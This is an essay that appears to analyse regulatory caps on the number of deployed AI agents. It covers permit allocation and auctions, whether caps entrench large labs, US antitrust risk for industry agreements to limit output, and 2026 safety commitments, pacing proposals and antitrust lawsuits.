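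In 2018 New York limited the number of ride-hailing vehicles. In theory, such a limit raises drivers' earnings because they spend less time without a passenger. If a driver is carrying passengers for 36 minutes of each hour instead of 30, fares per hour rise by 20%. Passengers may wait longer because fewer cars are free nearby. New drivers may gain little, since they might have to rent a licensed car from someone who owned one before the limit.

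Comparing earnings before and after the New York limit can't show how much of this happened, because the city introduced a minimum pay rule for ride-hailing drivers within months and the pandemic then cut travel sharply. Comparing New York with cities that had neither rule would account for the pandemic but not the pay rule. Comparing drivers who owned licensed cars with drivers who rented them would help, because a pay rule should benefit both groups, while a shortage of licences should mainly benefit the owners.

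The rent from a permit would go to the deployer, since AI agents, unlike taxis, have no drivers who could share it. But if only one model could do the job well, its developer could raise the price of tokens and take much of the rent, even if the regulator had given every permit to small deployers.

US mobile phone regulation offers a partial remedy for concentration. The FCC once set a fixed limit on how much mobile spectrum, the radio frequencies that phones use, one company could hold in an area. It later replaced the limit with case-by-case reviews of purchases that would take a company above a threshold. Both methods were meant to stop one company from buying the spectrum its competitors needed. Their effect on competition is hard to isolate because mergers between phone companies and new technology changed the market at the same time.

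If there were 10,000 agent permits, a 30% holding limit would restrict any one firm to 3,000, so it would take at least four firms to use them all. But a firm with better or safer agents couldn't serve everyone who wanted them. The regulator could raise that firm's limit after a review, for example if it had an excellent record.

The regulator could combine these measures by auctioning permits that last a month, limiting each owner to 30% of them, and letting a firm bid for more than 500 only after its agents had passed the safety gate. The public would receive most of the rent, and no firm would own an asset that lost its value when the cap rose. An entrant might still struggle to raise money for a service whose permits could become too expensive the following month, so the regulator could reserve a few hundred permits for entrants at a fixed price.

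### Would a cap protect the largest AI companies?

Critics of AI safety rules often argue that large companies want them in order to keep out competitors. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to companies that asked for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't mention volume caps. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar argument about Amodei's proposals, including restrictions on open-source models. It compares the proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generic drugs never reach the market.

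A cap could create a barrier for small firms even if it applied the same rules to every firm. If each firm had to prepare a safety case costing $1 million, this would add $10 per agent for a firm with 100,000 agents and $1,000 per agent for a firm with 1,000. Exempting small fleets from review would remove much of this disadvantage, though not for a small firm trying to grow.

The opposite argument is that a cap restrains the companies with the most computing power. Suppose every firm may run at most a million agents. A company with enough hardware for 7 million could no longer use most of it to run agents, while a rival with hardware for 500,000 could still use all of it. The cap would reduce the number of agents the larger company could run from 14 times its rival's number to twice that number.

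However, the larger company could use its spare chips to train a better model. Its rivals might catch up in the current market but fall further behind once that model is released. To prevent this, the government would have to limit computing for research as well, or let only the company's safer agents use the spare chips.

Foreign competition raises a similar problem. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". The AI Futures Project argues that limits on American AI development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy and weaker methods to steal. This argument applies much less to a volume cap, because American laboratories could keep improving their models and a Chinese company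 could learn from the output of even a few agents. American deployers could also lose customers abroad if foreign rivals had no cap.

Whether a cap helps the largest companies depends a good deal on the rule for dividing permits. Allocating permits by past use protects these companies, while setting the same ceiling for every company restrains them. Neither rule has yet been tried in an AI market, so the size of these effects is unknown.

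Competition can also reduce AI risk, as the EU's antitrust chief has argued (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). For example, dividing the permits among several firms that use different models could limit how many agents fail together, though less so if those models share weaknesses.

A regulator can also favour or punish particular firms. The AI Futures Project raises this concern about its proposed maximum level of risk, which would depend on experts' judgements and so be easier to use against one company than a uniform limit on computing. It suggests averaging the estimates of several outside assessors and giving each assessor the same weight for every company. A regulator that awarded permits based on safety records could do the same, so that no single assessor could decide which firm was allowed to grow.

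### When AI companies agree on a limit

The largest laboratories could adopt a cap without waiting for a law. But if four of them agreed to run no more than a million agents each, the agreement could be illegal in the United States under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harms. However, courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering their justification, because such agreements so often harm customers.

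Felstead's article is about a pause in AI development, which is arguably an agreement to limit output. A cap on agents looks even more like such an agreement, because it limits how much of an existing product companies may supply.

Good intentions might not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation, and successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If a court found that the web agent's customers had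 overpaid by $11 million in a year because of an agreed cap, the companies could owe $33 million.

The risk depends on how the companies coordinate. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a laboratory pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other laboratories then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The same three versions of the scheme could apply to a cap:

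| Form of cooperation | How it would work for a cap | Antitrust risk, by Felstead's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate voluntary decisions | Each company chooses its own cap under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | The auditor decides when each company must reduce its fleet | Higher, because one company's failure can reduce another's output |
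| Formal agreement between companies | Each promises the others to stay below a fixed number | Highest, because it openly limits supply |

If companies agree to cap the number of AI agents in use, each wants proof that the others are complying and a penalty if they don't. Written promises, inspections and penalties make the agreement credible, but they also make it legally dangerous because they are strong evidence that the companies made an agreement. A company that sets a cap independently avoids this problem but may lose customers to rivals that set none.

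A statute requiring the cap would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution for a pause but thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon.

### Commitments and pacing proposals in 2026

The main 2026 agreement between AI companies and the US government, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, doesn't appear to limit the number of agents. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported on 30 September that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed it. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how well the models' aims match what their developers intend. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to have an independent committee of each company's board review reports on the controls.

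President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers this voluntary approach a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The outside evaluation is the part of the agreement that matters most for a volume cap, because the evaluators could also count a company's agents if the company let them.

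On 4 September, legislators from California, Illinois and New York proposed something closer to a limit, a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* (Mills, 2026) describes a system in which AI developers would negotiate a shared pace of development with policymakers, and independent organisations would verify that they kept to it. Developers would also report "misalignment incidents" in a standard form.

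The framework concerns how fast companies develop AI, but a similar negotiation could produce a cap on agents. Companies would still face an antitrust risk if policymakers only helped them reach an agreement and no law required them to follow it. Smaller deployers might also be left out of the negotiation. If the four largest laboratories negotiated the number of permits, they would have a reason to ask for shares based on past use.

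The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) announced a letter from a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, who asked for federal legislation to ensure that AI development proceeds at an "intentional pace". They want federal oversight of safety testing, with states keeping their own power to oversee the industry. California state senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents a bill meant to keep safety in step with AI capabilities through transparency, accountability and safeguards. Neither announcement mentions a maximum number of agents.

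### What antitrust authorities have said

AI companies had begun cooperating before the Joint Commitment. In September, OpenAI's head of global policy said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Amodei had asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation.

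Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that the companies had also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration saw this as an attempt to keep out competitors. Ferguson had made the same objection in September. Law360 reported that another top US official was more cautious, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

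In September, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they accuse the companies of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow development. They claim the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). These are allegations, and public support for a slowdown may not amount to an agreement. Still, the case shows that companies can face a lawsuit without announcing a formal limit.

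Supporters of new legislation argue that fear of such cases prevents useful safety work. Lawfare suggested in March that Congress could create safe harbours, perhaps modelled on an existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security. Earlier in 2026, senators also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). No exemption is known to have become law as of 5 December.

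Opponents think the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is less hostile, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found little support for a special exemption among a panel of antitrust experts assembled by the Chamber, a business lobby. Most respondents saw value in official guidance, however. One recommended prompt answers when companies ask the Justice Department or the FTC to review a plan in advance. Another warned that if regulators accepted safety as an excuse for reducing competition, companies would soon propose other excuses. The panel's opinions have no legal authority.

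The two agencies are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead reports that several responses to the agencies' public inquiry asked for protection for AI safety work.

For a cap on agents, the guidelines would need to specify which information companies may share. Reports of a dangerous fault can help every deployer protect its customers. Monthly counts of each company's agents would help verify a cap, but they would also reveal to competitors how much each company was supplying, which is information a cartel needs. An auditor could collect the counts privately and tell companies only whether each one was above or below its limit.
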